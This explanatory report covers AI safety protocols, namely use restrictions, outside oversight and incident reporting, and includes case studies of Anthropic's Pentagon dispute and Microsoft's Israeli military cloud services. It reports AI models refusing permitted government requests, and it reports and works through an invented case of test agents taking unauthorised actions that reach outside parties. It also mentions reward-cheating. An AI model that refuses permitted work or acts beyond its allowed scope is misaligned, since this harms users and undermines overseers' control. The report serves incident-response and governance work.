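# AI safety protocols in practice: use restrictions, outside oversight and incident reporting from training to deployment

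## What a safety protocol contains and which stages it covers

A safety protocol is an organisation's written rules and procedures for limiting, checking and correcting what its AI systems do. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have these rules, and so do many of the firms and public bodies that use the models. Developers now sell AI agents, which are models with tools that let them send email, run programs or spend money as well as answer questions. This makes the rules more important, because an agent's mistake takes effect without anyone having to act on it.

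A protocol has three parts. Use restrictions set what people may use a system for. Oversight lets people outside the developer's management check the developer's work. Incident reporting covers what staff must do and whom they must tell when something goes wrong.

### Use restrictions

A provider can restrict a use in several ways. A usage policy is the published list of uses that it forbids to all its customers and users. The provider alone writes the list and can change it, and the usual penalty for a violation is closing the offender's account. A contract term is negotiated with one customer, binds only that customer, and may be stricter or looser than the general policy. If the customer breaks it, the provider can go to court or end the deal. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommends both in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but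 notes that licence terms are hard to enforce once customers can download a model and run it themselves. After a sale, according to the OECD, a provider can still apply pressure by withholding updates, support or servers, but this works only if the customer needs them.

Written rules depend on someone noticing when they are broken, whereas technical safeguards act on the request itself. Developers filter inputs and outputs, cap the number of outputs per hour, switch off functions, or train models to refuse certain requests. These measures run continuously, but they work on text and cannot determine the user's purpose. A question about lethal doses may come from a nurse or a poisoner, so a filter strict enough to block poisoners will also block many nurses.

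Limited access restricts who can use a model. The provider checks who a customer is, as a bank does, and opens the model or its riskier functions only to those who pass. Under staged access, vetted users get a model before the public does, or instead of the public. Honest users who fail the check or never apply don't get that access, and the initial check reveals little about what a customer will do a year later.

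Most providers combine these. A usage policy might ban breaking into computer networks, while a contract allows one security firm to attack the networks of clients who have asked for it. The filter then has to be looser for that firm's account than for others, and someone must first check that the firm is what it claims to be. If any of the four doesn't match the others, either the firm can't do its job or people without permission can use the model to attack networks.

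### Oversight

Contractors, usually called evaluators, test a model for dangerous abilities. Auditors compare what a company did with what it promised or what the law requires. Regulators have powers set by statute. Employees often see a problem first and can report it if law or company policy protects them from reprisals. Customers can complain, and so can people affected by a system they did not choose to use, such as job applicants whose CVs a model sorts.

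To judge oversight, one needs to know what the overseers are allowed to do as well as who they are. They may be allowed to read records or test the model, or to give advice that management is free to ignore. Some can publish without management's consent, and a few can stop a release or shut a system down. Different people often hold these powers. An evaluator can have deep access to a model but no right to publish, because the developer pays for the test and wrote the contract. A board committee may be able to block a release but never read a test log.

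In the playbook to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises companies to put testing and development under different managers and to protect whistleblowers. It also warns of "participation washing", in which consultation is only for show. NIST suggests that companies write down who will receive concerns about a system, and whether those people have authority to modify, limit or stop its use. That authority is a good test of any oversight scheme, and many advisory boards lack it.

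### Incidents, near misses and reports

In everyday use, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a control. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If a hospital's chatbot recommends ten times the proper dose, it is an incident if the patient takes it and a near miss if the pharmacist catches the error, but the hospital has the same fault to repair either way. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have defined narrower kinds of events that companies must report. US federal agencies have their own term for agents that act outside their operator's control.

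Older definitions of an incident came from computer security, where the system is the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that an agent that departs from its orders is instead the source. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft argued to NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to revise its general guidance on incidents, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

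People use "reporting" an incident to mean any of four acts. One is detecting, or noticing that something has happened, which is harder for AI than it sounds. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 thought that ordinary network monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised action. In a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) judged that both the methods and the shared vocabulary were at an early stage.

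Recording means keeping the evidence. A model may give a different output to the same request the next time, so investigators can't count on reproducing the event, and the log may be all they have. Notifying means telling particular people, such as the customer, the injured party or an authority, while publishing makes the information available to everyone.

An organisation can report an incident well and still fail to respond to it properly. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides on the practice of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a formal report as a one-way message to an authority within a deadline, whereas incident response happens in real time and involves everyone the incident affects. The slides advise lawmakers to avoid deadlines too short for a proper analysis, and caution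 against assuming that a duty to report replaces the ability to respond. Developers have an obvious interest in the advice on deadlines. The second point is hard to dispute, since a company can file a faultless report while its agent is still running.

### From training to withdrawal

*Operationalising AI Safety* (Dash, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an AI system into five stages, from planning and data collection to a final stage that covers deployment and everything after it. For safety protocols, a division into six stages is more useful because it treats internal use and withdrawal as separate stages. The six stages are training, evaluation, internal use, release, deployment and withdrawal.

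During training, the developer is responsible because it chooses the data and the conduct that training rewards. A cloud provider often owns the machines and handles their physical and network security. Poor data can make a model biased, and a badly chosen reward can make it cheat. Developers also train agents on long tasks with working tools, so a model can do damage before it is finished. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can also be stolen, and whoever copies them gets the model without the filters its developer would have put around it. The OECD suggests that a developer consider training a smaller model if it doubts that it can train a safe one at the planned size.

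Developers often bring in a contractor to help test a model, and the two share responsibility for the evaluation. Testers look for dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards reduced to find out what the model can do without them. They may miss an ability, or their test environment may not be isolated as intended. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

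Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using the model, often before the public knows about it. No outside customer can complain about problems, and usually no contract restricts how the developer uses the model. A model working as an agent may also have access to the company's code and passwords. The OECD includes misuse from internal use among the risks that companies should assess before deployment.

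Management decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which functions. The obvious danger is that it releases the model on too little evidence because a competitor is about to launch. If the model is downloadable, release is also the last real chance to control it, since nobody can recall the copies. The OECD advises companies to have a response plan ready by the time of release. The plan should settle which events call for a correction, who sits on the response team, which decisions software may make without a person, and how far the plan binds the company.

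Once a model is deployed, several parties share responsibility for it. The developer maintains the model, a cloud provider may host it, and a customer connects it to its own records or builds it into a product for its own users. Some of those users will misuse it. The model may also malfunction, or the customer may give it work that nobody tested it on. Each party then holds part of the evidence. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's workshop stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors.

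Withdrawal can be temporary or permanent. The developer has to switch the system off, and the customer needs a replacement. NIST cautions against indiscriminate deletion, because regulators or investigators may need the old model later, and advises companies to decide where they will store retired systems and for how long. The OECD asks for a high bar for bringing back a suspended system, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders.

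### One message, followed through a protocol

In an invented case, a developer has built an AI agent that handles purchasing and hired a contractor to test it on a simulated network. The agent's task is to find out why a delivery is late. The supplier in the exercise is fictional, but its name resembles that of a real engineering firm. At 14:05 on a Friday, the agent emails the real firm and asks for a customer's order history.

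This event is mild by the standards of 2026. The executive writing in TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing. By the executive's count, about half involved actions that reached an outside party.

A monitor on the contractor's mail gateway raises an alert because an email's address is not on the list of permitted destinations. The duty engineer opens the agent's log and finds an entry about an email to the simulated supplier. She checks the entry against the gateway's record, which the agent cannot edit, and finds that the address is real.

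Next she rates the severity on a scale from 1 to 4. She checks whether anybody has read the message, whether it contained passwords or personal data, and whether the agent tried to hide anything. The email held only a made-up order number, so the harm is slight, but the test's isolation has failed and the next message might be worse. She gives it a 3, which means she must reach a manager at the developer within the hour. Someone eager to finish before the weekend might be tempted to give it a 1, so a sensible protocol lets any member of staff raise a rating but requires a second signature to lower it. Because the message got out, this is an incident even though nobody has suffered. It would have been a near miss if the gateway had blocked the message.

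Containment should happen at the same time as the rating. The engineer stops the run, pauses the eleven other agents in the test and cancels their passwords and access keys. She does not wipe the machines, because they may hold evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the standards institute and two US security agencies, divides the response into keeping evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order directs US agencies to use the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) According to the National Law Review's account of the guidance, the evidence worth saving includes the model's weights, the network logs and the actions that the controls refused.

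At 15:30 the developer telephones the engineering firm and follows up in writing. It explains that an AI system under test sent the message, that the order does not exist, and that the cause is still unknown. It asks the firm not to reply and provides the message's full text and the number of a person to call. Meanwhile, the developer's lawyers check whether any law requires a report to an authority. The contract between the developer and the contractor should already state who calls the firm, because otherwise each will wait for the other. ExecutiveGov listed such clauses, on incident notice and vendors' duties, among the needs it reported from NIST's workshop.

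The search for the cause takes a week. The open connection is easy to explain, because the contractor and the developer had each assumed that the other's systems blocked outside mail. In earlier runs, the investigators find two more emails to outside addresses, both undeliverable, that no monitor had flagged. They also look at why the agent wrote to a real firm. Its instructions described every address as simulated and didn't mark the firm as off limits, so a better-behaved model might not have helped much.

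Under the new rules, both companies must test the isolation together before each run and sign the result, and the gateway holds mail to unknown addresses until a person has looked at it. Before the restart, the engineers replay the recorded run to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. The National Law Review article lists this check among the federal practices. A senior executive signs a note of the remaining risk. A month later, the developer publishes a one-page account that doesn't name the firm.

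### What the general management standards ask for

An organisation that has to write a protocol can start from three general documents. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, which deals with the organisation itself, NIST asks for written policies, named roles, an inventory of AI systems, staff training, and plans for incidents and for failures in bought-in systems. The framework describes a common way to score a system, risk ≈ impact × likelihood, so that the riskiest systems get the most attention. The organisation's leaders decide how high a score they will accept, which NIST calls their risk tolerance. NIST is revising the framework.

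ISO/IEC 42001 works in a similar way but leads to a certificate. ISO (2023), the international standards body, calls it the first management system standard for AI. According to TÜV NORD's outline, its requirements cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and continual improvement, and an annex contains controls specific to AI. Certification requires a two-stage audit and then periodic checks, according to DQS, which sells such audits. The auditors examine the management system, so a certificate is evidence of how a company makes and reviews its decisions. A company could hold one even if most experts thought selling its model was reckless.

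The OECD guidance, which the law firm Freshfields dates to 19 February 2026, covers more of the supply chain, from those who provide data, hardware and money to those who use AI. Its six steps are to embed responsible conduct in policy, identify harms, prevent or stop them, track the results, communicate, and help put right what went wrong. It is the most concrete of the three on use restrictions and suspension, but it presents nearly all of these measures as examples to consider. The OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". OECD Watch, a civil society network, welcomed the approach but was disappointed that the final text does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI.

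The three general standards are vague because they have to serve both a laboratory that trains the most capable models and a bakery with a chatbot, and a rule strict enough for the laboratory would be unreasonable for the bakery. Developers of the most capable models supply part of the missing detail in safety frameworks, which are published documents that tie dangerous abilities to required safeguards. But a developer can follow all three standards and still have to decide for itself whether to sell to an army, whether an evaluator may publish unfavorable findings, and how many hours may pass before the engineering firm is called.

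## Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons in Pentagon contracts

In 2026 the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two use restrictions. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The case is a hard test of whether a contract term can work as a safety measure, because the customer wanted the term removed and had far more power than an ordinary customer.

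### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

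At first the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept its limits on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

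Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Anthropic didn't think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows a kind of monitoring that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the current rules. It also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

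Anthropic's surveillance limit restricts more than the law does. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone location records from a data broker. Without AI, its officers would have time to study only a few people. With a model, they could go through everyone's records and list all the regular visitors to a mosque or a gun club. An "all lawful uses" clause would permit that search, but Anthropic's term would forbid it.

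Two episodes damaged the talks. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. The proposal offered some flexibility, but Michael saw it as a request for an approval role in military operations, and it's easy to see why an officer would hate the idea. Later, while talking to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no record of what worried the executive and no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop Claude's use in the operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

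### The directives and the March designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

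The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred every military contractor, supplier or partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have prevented a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its own accounting. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude.

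Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal determination a day later. On 4 March the department sent Anthropic separate notices under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That same morning, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm.

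Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the act sends an excluded company straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation and the two directives in Lin's court in California.

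On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that suspended the measures before her until she could decide the case. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the administration then removed the labels and allowed federal staff to use Claude again.

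The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. According to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial loss against having courts manage the department's supply of AI during an active military conflict. Defence contractors therefore still couldn't use Claude on the department's contracts, but other agencies could use it.

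### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under § 3252, finding no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The statute defines such a risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system. Congress wrote this definition in 2010 out of concern about attacks through a globalised technology industry, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

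Section 3252 also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record showing that the department had considered any alternative. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. Section 3252 gives the secretary no power over other agencies, or over a contractor's dealings unrelated to national security systems.

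On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (Some press reports, including one quoted in PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), named Henderson as the author of the majority opinion.) Section 4713 uses "any person" where § 3252 uses "an adversary", and "otherwise manipulate" where § 3252 uses "otherwise subvert". The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", regardless of motive. Because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, Katsas considered manipulation a "certainty" as well as a risk, even though he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

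Anthropic had argued that Congress meant things like sabotage, malicious code and compromised foreign technology. Henderson also thought the majority had read the word too broadly. A US news report, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, quotes her view that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

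The difference in wording does explain how one company could fall under one statute and outside the other. But "any person" only settles who can create a risk, and the harder question is which acts count. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. The secretary must still find a danger to national security before he excludes anyone, but he has a great deal of discretion, and a supplier can no longer protect itself by being open about its restrictions.

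The courts also split over procedure. Lin held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting before it gave Anthropic a proper chance to respond, and that the department's procedural errors under § 3252 mattered. The D.C. Circuit majority treated procedural shortfalls under § 4713 as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That may well be true, but the same reasoning would excuse any official who had already decided.

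### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking

The First Amendment protects a contractor that criticises the government in public, but it doesn't oblige the government to accept that contractor's terms. Much therefore depends on whether the department would have done the same to a company that refused the clause but kept quiet.

Lin answered no. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin relied on the government's own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic in a post of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a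 memorandum as one of the reasons its risk level had risen.

Lin also noted that no official had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, although Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and the private emails had stayed respectful. The government replied that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. But in another filing it said it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that even signing would not have spared Anthropic the measures.

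The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the contract terms, not because it advocated AI safety. In an April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel had already called the refusal the impetus for the determination.

The two years of tolerance are slightly weaker evidence than Lin thought, because the department had since changed its policy and wanted Claude for a new platform. A dispute over terms could explain why it stopped using Claude, but it's much harder to see how that could explain a government-wide ban or an order to contractors to stop even unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing those broad directives, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion. Anthropic's refusal may explain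 the exclusion, and anger at its publicity may explain the broader directives, in which case each court was right about part of what happened.

### The contract term and the trained model

Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits and couldn't see the department's prompts. Claude's training can still lead it to refuse requests when no contract requires it to. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. According to PJ Media, the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

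A contract's use restrictions don't determine what the model refuses. For example, the model may refuse an analyst's request to summarize intercepted death threats because the text is violent, even though the contract allows the request. The model may also process the private messages of thousands of Americans if another office submits them in small, ordinary-looking batches. The contract forbids this, but the clause wouldn't stop the office unless someone reported the breach. Deleting the clause wouldn't help the analyst, because the refusal comes from the model.

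Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later abandoned that claim, and Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The D.C. Circuit relied on what happens before deployment, and found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Katsas thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorised, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

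The majority was right about the technology on this point. The supplier shapes each new version, whatever the contract's terms, and a customer that wants the newest model has to accept the supplier's training choices. Lin found, however, that updating Claude means replacing the whole model, and that the department and outside cloud providers test each replacement before operational use, which reduces the danger. Those tests could still miss a refusal that appears only in rare conditions, so some distrust is reasonable. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to its competitors, and the remaining issue was whether the department trusted Anthropic.

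### The position since September

The § 4713 exclusion remains in force, and Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic from the other measures. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to look for indirect as well as direct uses of Claude, and to be careful about what they certify to the government. A contractor that has removed Claude from its own computers might still depend on it through a subcontractor's software.

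The government has been less consistent. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April, when the § 4713 designation was already in force.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticised the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also urged a rehearing.

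The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What "all lawful uses" asks of other suppliers

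Hegseth's January memorandum covers every contract for AI services, so OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft face the same demand when they sell to the department. If a supplier accepts the clause, the only limits on use are the law and the department's interpretation of it. If Congress or a court changes the law, the permitted uses change without a new negotiation. A promise to obey existing law adds little protection beyond a remedy for breach of contract, whereas a ban on a specific use, like Anthropic's, applies even where the law allows that use.

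OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business, so his verdict is weak evidence about the deal. Unlike Anthropic's contractual limits, technical safeguards could block a request that the supplier never sees, but they can't determine a user's purpose.

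Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did four technology trade associations. Lin, citing a brief filed in her own court, wrote that the associations' members feared the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without prior findings or process.

### Who may limit a lawful use

Hegseth's case rests on democratic accountability, because voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces but not Anthropic's executives. On this argument, a company that bans a lawful use takes part of a military decision away from people who answer to voters for it, so a supplier should accept all lawful uses or leave the market.

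The premise is sound, but the next step in the argument is weaker, because Anthropic could withhold its own model but had no power to forbid autonomous weapons. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to one of them. The department's best reply is that it can come to depend on a supplier. Once its staff have built their work around Claude, replacing it takes months, and a disagreement might come during a war. The proposed telephone calls gave a concrete example of that worry. The worry is a good reason to choose a more accommodating supplier at the start, or to pay for a second one, but it doesn't show that a company is a saboteur because it disagrees openly.

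Anthropic bases its argument about weapons on what it has learned from training and testing Claude. It has seen how the model fails and believes these failures could kill the wrong people. A manufacturer that believes this may refuse to supply its product for weapons, even to a customer willing to take the risk. The department can answer that it also tests models and knows far more about combat. It might add that an imperfect machine could be better than a slow human when missiles are arriving. These arguments become stronger as models improve, so a limit based on reliability should come with a test for lifting it.

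The same argument is much weaker for surveillance. Claude might gather too much information by mistake, as Anthropic warned, but a model that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance easier. The main objection is to the power such a system would give the state. Anthropic is entitled to refuse on moral grounds, as any seller is, but its engineering knowledge gives it no special authority over how much privacy Americans should have.

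One reason to want legislation is that Anthropic's term protects Americans only from surveillance that uses Claude, and the Pentagon can go to another supplier. A later chief executive could also drop the term in a private negotiation. The "all lawful uses" clause relies on laws that, in Anthropic's view, Congress did not write with AI in mind. A statute could bind every agency and every model, and voters could see who had supported it. But Congress may take years to act, and agencies could search people's records in the meantime. A supplier's refusal is a reasonable stopgap until then, though it gives the public no say in the rule.

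## Microsoft and the Israeli military: a use ban the provider could not check

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the cloud and AI services it sold to an Israeli military unit, after finding evidence that partly supported press reports of mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms already banned such surveillance. The Israeli defence ministry had accepted this ban, whereas the customer in the Pentagon dispute openly demanded the removal of a surveillance limit. Microsoft says it didn't know what the Israeli unit was storing.

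### Two reviews and a newspaper report

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rents out storage, computing power and AI services such as translation. In early 2025 employees and the public were complaining about press reports that the Israeli military was using Azure in the war in Gaza. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) published the result of a first review by its own staff and an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

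On 6 August the British newspaper the Guardian published a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and a Hebrew-language outlet. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the +972 version, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. It describes how Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, moved recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls into a separate area of Azure. Azure let the unit keep almost everyone's calls, whereas its own servers had room only for those of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects.

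According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's collection had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports that the military used AI on Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which officers could then compare with the output of Israel's own targeting systems. The OECD's public monitor classes the case as an AI incident in its entry *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025).

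Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, before the review had ended, the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy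 commitments to customers.

Microsoft admitted less than many retellings suggest. It confirmed the storage, its location and the use of AI, but not that the files were intercepted calls or that anyone had used them to choose targets.

The decision also came late. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reported that the archive of calls held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the military commented. The archive therefore probably still existed after Microsoft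 stopped providing the services.

### What Microsoft could see

Smith told employees that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The AI code of conduct that Microsoft published in April 2025 doesn't contain that phrase. It bans unlawful surveillance and, separately, the ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without "valid consent". Read literally, the second ban would cover a police wiretap with a judge's warrant, because the suspect hasn't consented. Such broad wording leaves Microsoft to decide when to enforce the ban. The code applies to AI services, while the company's general terms cover ordinary storage.

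Microsoft's code of conduct leaves much of the checking to customers. They must test their applications, keep people in charge of important decisions and give users a way to report abuse. This is reasonable for a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it does very little when the customer's leadership has ordered the forbidden use.

In the second review, Microsoft and its lawyers relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. An investigator can tell from such records that a customer rents a huge amount of storage in the Netherlands and pays for translation, but may not be able to tell whether the files contain civilians' phone calls or the army's own radio traffic.

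The second review probably succeeded where the first had failed because the Guardian had told Microsoft what to look for. The first reviewers were asking whether Microsoft's products had harmed anyone in Gaza, which can't be determined from invoices. The new allegations, which Microsoft described in August as "additional and precise", specified a unit, a country and a type of file, so the lawyers could search the accounts for a match.

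However, customer privacy explains only part of what Microsoft missed. According to the leaked documents, its engineers dealt with Unit 8200 daily, and the unit told the company that it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including top secret material. An intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of room for audio files, and added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft could have questioned why a signals intelligence agency had so much audio without opening any of the files.

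Microsoft denies that its leadership supported the surveillance project and says that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended only ten minutes of a 2021 meeting with the unit's commander. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at headquarters came to suspect that some Israeli employees had not told them everything. The inquiry looked at whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. Several of those who managed the unit's projects had served in it or were still reservists. If these accounts are right, headquarters lacked information that some employees had, and a promise not to read customers' files does not excuse that.

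### Four arrangements

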